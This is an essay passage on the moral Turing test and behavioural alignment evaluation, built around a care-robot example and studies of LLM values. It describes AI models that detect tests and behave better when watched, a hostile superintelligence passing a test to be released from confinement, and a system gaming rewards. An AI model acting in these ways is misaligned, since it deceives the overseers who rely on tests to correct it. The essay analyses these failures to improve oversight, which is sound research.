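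*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) is more optimistic. The study added morally irrelevant noise to cases and asked eight models to pick out the features that mattered. The noise changed how many features the models listed but had much less effect on what the lists meant. For example, a model might list "pain" and "distress" separately in one version and together in another.

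This may be consistent with the experiments by Libert and colleagues, in which rewording a dilemma could almost completely change a model's choice, because the two studies tested different things. A model can notice the same features every time and still weigh them differently, just as two jurors can agree on the facts and disagree on the verdict. If both results are right, the models go wrong after they notice the features. MINT Research Lab suspects a similar gap between knowing and doing, where a model reasons well when asked a moral question but fails to spot one in the middle of another task. Spotting the question matters more for alignment, since no one will tell the model that the woman's pain raises one.

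In a 2026 roadmap, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why such testing is difficult. According to Libert and colleagues, who build on it, the roadmap describes a *facsimile problem*, in which a model copies the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. Models are trained on many discussions of patients who refuse treatment, so a good paragraph about such a patient may be little more than recall. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes two further problems from the roadmap. Moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, including some that are not moral. The time of day, for example, becomes morally relevant when a drug must be taken with food. A model can also answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint.

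The last problem looks different for alignment. A moral agent who was a Kantian in the morning and a utilitarian in the afternoon would seem to have no convictions. But a model that serves millions of people who disagree may need to understand both positions, and being able to argue either on request could be useful. However, its users can't accept it switching between them unasked when it decides what to do.

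### What two developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI have published long documents describing how they want their models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, with a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. It cares more about whether Claude acts well in practice than about Claude's ethical theory. This is close to what Wallach and Vallor recommend. But Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, generally above its other ethical commitments. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, but it should not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work or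 resist being shut down. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could end up with bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and correct the mistake.

OpenAI relies more on a chain of command. In the late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules outrank instructions from companies that build products on its models, and those companies' instructions outrank the user's. The model is supposed to pursue only the goals that follow from these instructions, and not others such as preserving itself or enforcing morality on its own initiative. It still needs judgement to work out what people mean by their instructions and to notice when following them would cause harm.

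The two documents describe a good model differently, but they would probably lead to similar behaviour when the care robot loses its connection. The company requires the robot to consult first. Under OpenAI's approach, the robot has no authority to set that rule aside. Anthropic's approach allows more moral judgement but prefers raising concerns or declining to act over drastic steps taken alone. Either robot would probably tell the woman what was wrong and look for someone who could help. Both companies want a model that can recognize a moral problem, but they limit what it may do in response.

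Under Anthropic's position, a model with good values would sometimes defer when it should not. The company accepts this drawback because nobody can yet check reliably whether a model's values are good. The priority on oversight should therefore weaken as checking improves, and the constitution describes that priority as suited to the current period.

### Good morals and unsafe machines

The philosopher William D'Alessandro gives a more general reason for caution in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024). He argues that a machine can be safe or morally aligned without being both, and that people should prefer safety when the two conflict. He concentrates on deontology, the family of theories based on duties and prohibitions. He argues that machines following standard versions of it need not be especially safe, although its ban on harming people even for a good cause makes it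 look like a safe choice.

This could happen, for example, if a machine reasoned from the common view that avoiding harm matters more than providing benefits. Some philosophers have concluded from a similar view that it is wrong to have children, since every life contains some suffering and nobody misses out by never being born. A machine that accepted their conclusion could spend decades persuading people to stop having children without breaking any rule against violence or deceit.

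A defender of moral competence could reply that this machine has a moral theory but lacks judgment, since a competent moral agent who found herself working towards human extinction would suspect that she had made a mistake. That is a fair reply to this example, but sensible people have also been confidently wrong about moral questions, and a machine's mistakes could have much larger effects. D'Alessandro's argument is a good reason to keep the ability to correct a machine, however well it reasons, but it does not show that people could get by with a machine that reasons badly.

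### Whether a machine has to feel

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Moral zombies* (2021) that algorithms are not moral agents because they do not feel. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that is exactly like a person but has no experiences, and Véliz thinks algorithms are similar in the ways that matter for morality. In her view, one has to know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone. An algorithm has never felt anything, so its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps weighted by importance. A being that cannot value anything cannot act for moral reasons, so it cannot be autonomous or accountable.

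The claim that understanding requires experience is open to doubt. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and one of them could presumably become a good doctor who took her patients' pain seriously. Véliz could answer that such a doctor knows what it is for something to be bad because she has been frightened, sad or lonely, while a machine that feels nothing has no such experience.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis supervised by Véliz, Semler (2025) takes the opposite view of consciousness but agrees that existing systems are not moral agents. Semler argues that they lack the mental states that intentional action requires and have only a minimal level of the moral competence that moral agency needs. Semler also objects to delegating moral decisions to them, even when their outputs are accurate and reliable, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. If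 a hospital lets a program decide which of two patients gets the last bed, the program might choose correctly, but nobody has made the choice for a moral reason.

Neither Véliz's argument nor Semler's shows that such a machine would be misaligned. A machine that followed Véliz's list of weighted values might behave very well. If it instead kept missing what mattered to people because it had no feelings, its moral competence would be poor, and researchers could look for that without knowing anything about its experiences. Semler's objection is about which decisions people should hand over to machines, and it would apply even to a perfectly aligned program.

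### Sorting the capacities

Some of these capacities belong to thin moral agency, or competence alone, and others to thick agency.

| Capacity | Kind of agency | Does alignment need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing what matters morally | Thin | Yes, where designers cannot list the cases in advance |
| Weighing norms that conflict | Thin | Yes, at least well enough to know when to ask a person |
| Judging like cases alike, including hypothetical ones | Thin | Yes, since people cannot otherwise predict what it will do |
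| Giving reasons that match the act | Thin | Yes, if people are to correct it as it works |
| Using language | Neither by itself | Very useful, and perhaps necessary for complex tasks |
| Stable good character | Thin if it means reliable dispositions, thick if it means caring | Reliable dispositions, yes; caring is disputed |
| Feeling | Thick, on some accounts | Only if competence turns out to depend on it |
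| Choosing its own values | Thick | No, and it could work against alignment |
| Being answerable for harm | Thick | No |

The "yes" answers apply to machines in open settings. The software that warns emergency operators about heart attacks needs none of these capacities, because a person takes over before any moral question comes up.

Intentions, the first item on Arnold and colleagues' list, do not fit clearly into either group. If Semler is right that present systems have no mental states, they have no intentions in the full sense. But the people around a robot mostly need to know what it is about to do and what it is trying to achieve, and a plan they can read and interrupt would give them that information.

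The conflict over autonomy is sharpest in *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023). Gudmunsen holds that a moral agent must respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, but need not be conscious. He thinks artificial systems normally fail to meet both conditions at once. In his view, a machine that takes its moral judgements from people is deferring to them, so it is not responsible for what it does, and designed systems in general are not autonomous. He suggests letting artificial agents evolve instead, partly because agents with values of their own could offer a perspective that human beings lack. That perspective might be useful to philosophy, but nobody would have chosen the values such agents ended up with, which is close to what alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

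Thick agency still matters when something goes wrong. Suppose the care robot cannot reach the supervisor and gives the woman the painkiller, which makes her seriously ill. Thin capacities help people find out what happened, such as whether the robot failed to notice that she had already taken a dose or gave too little weight to the rule about consulting. But these capacities do not settle who owes her an apology or compensation, or who deserves blame.

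Semler separates beings whose acts can be morally wrong from beings that can also be responsible for those acts, and thinks this distinction helps explain genuine responsibility gaps. A machine of the first kind could wrong the woman without being a proper target of blame. But people may still be to blame, since the company decided to use a robot that could open the medicine cabinet without permission, and somebody chose to give it only one connection to the supervisor.

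## What rejecting the test implies for checking alignment

Before a company puts a care robot in patients' homes, it has to find out how the robot will behave there. It can question the robot, give it simulated cases or watch it at work. These are all behavioural tests, because the company judges the robot by what it says and does. The moral Turing test is a behavioural test too, so philosophers' reasons for rejecting it may also be reasons for alignment researchers to distrust their own checks.

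Estrada suggests that the test may still be useful to someone who wants only to align machines with human values, not to build a moral agent. Whether he is right depends on the particular objection to the test.

| Ground for rejecting the moral Turing test | Does it count against behavioural tests of alignment? |
|---|---|
| Imitating a moral agent does not make a machine one | No |
| A moral agent needs an inner life, or must be open to responsibility | No |
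| Computers do not grasp meaning | Only if this makes them behave badly |
| A deceptive machine can pass | Yes, in full |
| The reasoning stays hidden | Yes, in full |
| Stated reasons need not lead to the matching act | Yes, in full, where the test relies on what the machine says |
| One failure can undo earlier evidence | Yes, but the amount of harm matters more |
| Human conduct is too low a standard | Yes, and it also counts against training on human approval |
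| Observers disagree about what is moral | Yes, until someone decides whose values the machine should follow |

Objections about agency do not apply to checking alignment. If a robot brings the right tablets and respects refusals, an argument that it has no conscience is no reason for the company to expect it to behave worse later. Stahl's doubts about meaning are a borderline case, because a computer that cannot tell which facts matter will sooner or later do the wrong thing, but evaluators can look for such mistakes without a theory of meaning.

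Antipov's worry about programming errors still applies in full, because an error in the code that counts tablets is just as dangerous in a machine that nobody considers a moral agent.

A single failure matters for slightly different reasons when judging a person's honesty and when checking a robot's alignment. Stealing five pounds from a patient can reveal as much about a carer's honesty as stealing five hundred. A company checking alignment cares more about the damage. It might tolerate a robot that is rude once a month but not one that gives a double dose of medicine once a year. It might not tolerate the rudeness either if it came from a fault that could also cause a double dose.

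### Passing because it pays

An early comment on an internet forum rejects the moral Turing test entirely on grounds of alignment. The commenter thought that Allen, Varner and Zinser paid too much attention to whether a machine could be truly moral, and that it would be more urgent to keep a superintelligent machine from turning people into paperclips. The commenter pointed out that a paperclip maximizer would pass the test if passing led people to relax or to release it from confinement. So would any other hostile superintelligence with a basic knowledge of human culture and something to gain.

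This objection applies to any behavioural test that a machine can recognize and has a reason to pass. Suppose an evaluator thinks a robot is 90% likely to be aligned, and that an aligned robot always passes. If a misaligned robot would pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability of alignment to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 0.98.$$

If a misaligned robot is clever enough to pass every time, a pass leaves the probability at 90% and the evaluator learns nothing. A test that is informative about a simple machine can therefore be worthless for a more capable one.

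A machine can do better in a test than in use without being superintelligent or wanting anything. Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, give the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers found a way to adjust a car's emissions when the car detected a test. The regulators' tests were strict, but they measured only how the car behaved while being tested. Researchers have since found that some language models can also detect tests, and that monitoring models' reasoning has become a less reliable safeguard.

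Evaluators can make their tests look more like ordinary use, which should help with machines that detect only crude signs of a test. But they can't do this for every situation that worries them. For example, they can't safely give a robot control of a hospital's entire drug supply to find out what the robot would do.

### What models say and what they do

Researchers can easily ask a language model about its values, and often do. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses questions based on the World Values Survey and a psychological theory of basic values. It reports that advanced models converge on a narrow, idealized core of values rather than reflecting the diversity of human values.

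The paper also notes that researchers usually have to infer a model's values from its behaviour. It therefore treats a value as something a model expresses with a certain probability, which makes sense when a small change in the wording of a question can reverse the answer.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that models endorsed on a 40-item questionnaire with the values their decisions expressed in scenarios. On the questionnaire, models favoured benevolence, concern for everyone's welfare and independence over power, achievement and tradition. The average correlation between the values they endorsed and those their decisions expressed was only 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. At that level, the values they endorsed accounted for about 10% (0.32 squared) of the variation in the values their decisions expressed.

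People did only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.41, or about 17%. The models also chose much as people did, since the correlation between human and model decisions in the scenarios was 0.99. Anyone who used these scenarios as a moral Turing test might well pass the models, but would still have a poor idea of what a model would do from the values it claims. An employer has the same problem with a human carer and deals with it partly by asking her previous employers how she behaved. (The scenario decisions are also answers to written questions, so the gap between a model's words and its deeds could be larger than these figures suggest.)

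Getting a model to reason first does not seem to solve the problem. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) used 4,941 scenarios to compare models' stated values, their reasoning and the dialogue they then wrote. The dialogue consistently failed to match the stated values, even when the models reasoned explicitly. The researchers call this *pseudo-deliberation*. A care robot with this fault might write that the patient's choice comes first, reason carefully about why, and then pressure her into taking the tablet. An evaluator who read only the robot's reasoning would miss the pressure.

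The gap may also depend on *post-training*, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The subtitle of *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) states that post-training decides whether language models act on their own moral judgment. If so, evidence about one version of a model may not apply to the next, even if both answer moral questions the same way.

### Approval from people who can be wrong

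Human conduct is too low a standard for a machine that could do better. Human approval has a related flaw as a training target, because people can only penalize the faults they notice.

Suppose a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together and the model does not know. Raters approve of an honest "I don't know" 40% of the time. They reject every invented answer they recognize, but they recognize only 30% of them and approve of the rest. Training on their approval will then favour invented answers, although every rater prefers the truth to a fabrication. It will favour honesty only if raters recognize more than 60% of the invented answers.

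If the same kind of people check the finished model, they will miss the invented answers they missed during training, and training will have made the model better at producing answers that get past them. A pharmacist with a reference book would be a better judge, because she could catch errors that the raters miss.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, also question using human performance as a standard for AI. They note that a doctor reading an X-ray usually gives a definite diagnosis, whereas a diagnostic AI gives a degree of confidence. To compare the two, someone has to choose the confidence at which the AI's answer counts as "yes", and that choice can change the result. Similarly, a care robot that is 60% sure a patient understands her refusal may look more or less respectful than a human carer, depending on where its makers set the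 threshold.

### Benchmarks for ethics and for values

LaCroix and Luccioni mainly argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark combines a set of data with a way of scoring a model against it. In image recognition, the data might be photographs with labels such as "zebra". They cite an average labelling error rate of 3.3% in commonly used datasets. Researchers could calculate that figure only because there are correct labels to compare with. To calculate an error rate for a set of moral verdicts, they would already need to have the correct verdicts.

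Their main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which people from many countries decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Some choices were between passengers and pedestrians, others between the young and the old. If one company's car matched the players' choices 95% of the time and a competitor's car 90%, the first company could advertise its car as more ethical. But, like the ratings of GPT-4's answers, the score would measure only what people prefer. Companies may also have an incentive to get the ethics wrong, since buyers might prefer a car that always protects its passengers.

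LaCroix and Luccioni argue that anyone who claims to benchmark ethics assumes *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Philosophers dispute moral realism. On some views, "stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude, and on others it is false, because nothing is right or wrong. A possible objection is that researchers can test whether a program recognizes unicorns even though there are no unicorns. LaCroix and Luccioni answer that such a test uses real pictures, which people agree are pictures of unicorns. Researchers could build the moral equivalent, but it would test whether a program recognizes social conventions, not ethics.

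They recommend talking about values instead. Values always belong to someone, so a company that claims its robot is aligned has to say whose values it means. This would make many claims clearer. For example, there may be no agreed test for whether a robot is ethical, but there is one for whether it tells patients what is in their food and whether most of them want it to.

The change helps with disagreement among observers but much less with the other objections. LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that an ethics benchmark is impossible even if there are moral facts, because a machine in the real world can meet an unlimited number of situations and any dataset will miss rare ones. In an unfamiliar situation, a chess program can only lose a game, but a care robot can hurt someone. This is a good argument against trusting a high score, but it applies just as much to values, since a benchmark of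 patients' wishes will also leave out rare cases such as the woman who says no after a fall.

"Impossible" therefore seems too strong, because a benchmark that misses rare situations can still reveal faults. It also seems too selective, because if missing cases did make benchmarks impossible, researchers could not benchmark alignment with values either.

Their definition of alignment, like LaCroix's work on language, counts unequal information as a source of misalignment. A benchmark score leaves much of that inequality in place. Inspecting how the machine works, as Arnold and Scheutz recommend, would reduce it.

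### Estrada's charge against Arnold and Scheutz

Estrada says the lack of connection between Arnold and Scheutz's 2016 paper and their 2017 paper with Kasenberg makes the moral Turing test look irrelevant or unhelpful to the discussion of alignment.

He is right about the missing connection. Arnold and colleagues mention the test only once in the 2017 paper, as an example of an idea for evaluating a system's ethics. They say that few programmes of this kind have been worked out, then move on to machine learning.

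However, the two papers make much the same argument, that behaviour does not reveal the reasons for it. The 2016 paper applies this to judges who try to work out a machine's reasons in the moral Turing test, and the 2017 paper applies it to a machine that tries to work out people's reasons through inverse reinforcement learning. Arnold and colleagues say that even a machine that had observed the right behaviour in every situation would know what to do but not why.

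They illustrate the difference with a machine standing in a queue. If asked what it is doing, it could describe what it has learned queuing looks like, say that it wants a ticket, or explain how queues work. People need all of these answers at different times, but a record of where other people stood would only help the machine give the first.

The papers, which both have a form of the word "accountable" in their titles, also propose much the same remedy. In 2016 Arnold and Scheutz wanted explicit norms for verification, and the 2017 paper proposes explicit legal, ethical and moral principles.

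The 2017 paper also does not depend on whether machines can be genuine moral agents. It credits inverse reinforcement learning with concentrating on what a system does and setting aside questions of consciousness and personhood. It disagrees with alignment researchers about methods. It argues that the field has moved away from building ethics into a system and towards constraining it from outside, and that this leaves out something safe conduct requires.

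Arnold and Scheutz connect alignment to their rejection of the moral Turing test in "The 'big red button' is too late", which Estrada does not discuss. The paper is about emergency switches for dangerous AI, and argues that a system may have done harm or learned bad habits before anyone presses the button. For example, a system with good manners might be using them to collect rewards in ways its makers never intended. Arnold and Scheutz cite this kind of worry as a reason to think the moral Turing test relies too heavily on imitation. The tension Estrada noticed is therefore mostly a matter of presentation.

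Arnold and colleagues are happy for a machine to learn norms from human examples, provided that people can read the norms it ends up with. This is another sign that their better objection to the moral Turing test is about hidden reasoning. The phrase "unbridgeable gulf" suggests that the trouble is imitation itself, but if it were, one might expect the test's critics to distrust all learning from human examples.

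The tension would be real for some other critics. Someone who rejects the test because judges can't see a machine's reasoning should not declare a model aligned because it did well on a questionnaire. Someone who rejects it because human conduct is too low a standard should not treat the approval of ordinary raters as conclusive evidence that a model behaves well. Antipov has a milder version of the problem, since programming errors make the test weaker evidence of both ethical safety and moral agency, though he does not claim that the test proves either. LaCroix and Luccioni also have a version of the problem, because their argument about rare situations applies to value alignment too, which is what they prefer to discuss.

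Beavers can consistently reject the moral Turing test and accept behavioural tests of alignment, because his concern is what morality is, not how a machine will behave. Yampolskiy is also consistent, because he asks for proofs of safety instead of tests.

### Verifying a trained network

If behavioural tests are not enough, evaluators need some way to verify systems that nobody programmed by hand. Arnold and Scheutz doubt that verification, as they use the term, is possible for machines that learn from rewards, because any rules in such machines are at best implicit. They settle for testing these machines continually, which they admit falls short of verification.

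A language model cannot be tested exhaustively, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word parts allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just 20 of them. But evaluators can ask counterfactual questions of a network more easily than of a person. They can give it the case of the confused woman a thousand times from the same starting point, changing her age, her words or the drug, without fatigue or memory of earlier versions affecting its answers. This was an important part of what Arnold and Scheutz wanted from verification, but the results are still behaviour, and a network that recognized the test could behave differently and make them misleading.

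Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a network instead. In the care robot, they might look for a pattern that appears whenever a patient refuses something. Finding one would show only that the network registers refusals, so they would then suppress the pattern and see whether the robot stopped respecting refusals. If it did, they would have good evidence that the pattern affects the decision, but they would still not know whether another pattern could override it in a situation they had not tested. Full verification requires an account of everything that can affect the decision, which is much harder than finding one pattern that does.

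As mentioned earlier, reasoning models can encode deceptive intent while their output looks cooperative. This finding is encouraging because researchers could find signs of deception that a judge reading the output would miss.

Even a good deception detector would leave people a lot of work. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector flags 95% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it will flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the honest ones. Only about 9% of the flagged answers will be deceptive, and the detector will miss five deceptive ones. It may help people choose which answers to investigate, but it can't verify that an answer is honest.

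Another option is to verify only part of the system. Engineers could let a network interpret what the robot sees and hears, and leave the decision to a separate program with readable norms. Evaluators could check that program in much the way Arnold and Scheutz want. But its norms would apply only if the network described the situation correctly. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a self-driving car that learns to stop recognizing pedestrians who are waiting at junctions, because recognizing them slows it down. The car could then speed past them even if its program contained a correct rule about slowing down for pedestrians.

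### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Engineers in other fields rarely know everything about a system before they put it to use. In safety-critical industries, they have long written *safety cases*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe these in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. They call the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI "nascent" and want to rethink the foundations of such cases.

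A safety case can combine several kinds of evidence, so the company does not have to choose between behavioural tests and complete verification. For the care robot, the company might claim that mistakes with medicine will not seriously harm the woman, and support this with narrower claims:

- *The robot cannot give her an overdose.* A mechanical dispenser releases one evening's tablets at a time, whatever the network decides. Engineers can verify this by inspecting the dispenser.
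- *She will not miss a week of tablets without anyone noticing.* A nurse reads the dispenser's record every morning. The company can check this against the nurse's own records.
- *The robot can usually tell when a refusal needs a nurse's attention.* The evidence is a mixture of simulated cases, supervised visits and whatever researchers have found inside the network.

The objections to the moral Turing test apply mainly to the claim about refusals. The company can accept some uncertainty about that claim because the dispenser and the nurse limit the effects of a mistake.

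This works only if the safeguards do not share a weakness. If the robot misreads one refusal in 100 and the nurse overlooks one problem in 100, both will fail about once in 10,000 refusals, provided the failures are independent. They are not independent if the nurse relies on the robot's summary. When the woman mumbles "later" and the robot takes this for a refusal, it will also report a refusal to the nurse, who then has no way to spot the mistake. The two safeguards together are then hardly better than the robot alone. A deceptive machine would be worse, since it would have a reason to make its summaries look right.

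Safety cases are also harder to write for machines with wider powers. A company can put a mechanical limit on tablets, but an equivalent is hard to think of for an agent that sends emails, writes software and spends money. More of the safety case then has to rest on claims about how the network will behave, where the evidence is weakest.

Someone must also decide which harms the case should cover. Even if the company proved every claim about doses, the robot could still deceive the woman by crushing tablets into her pudding, because those claims don't cover deception.
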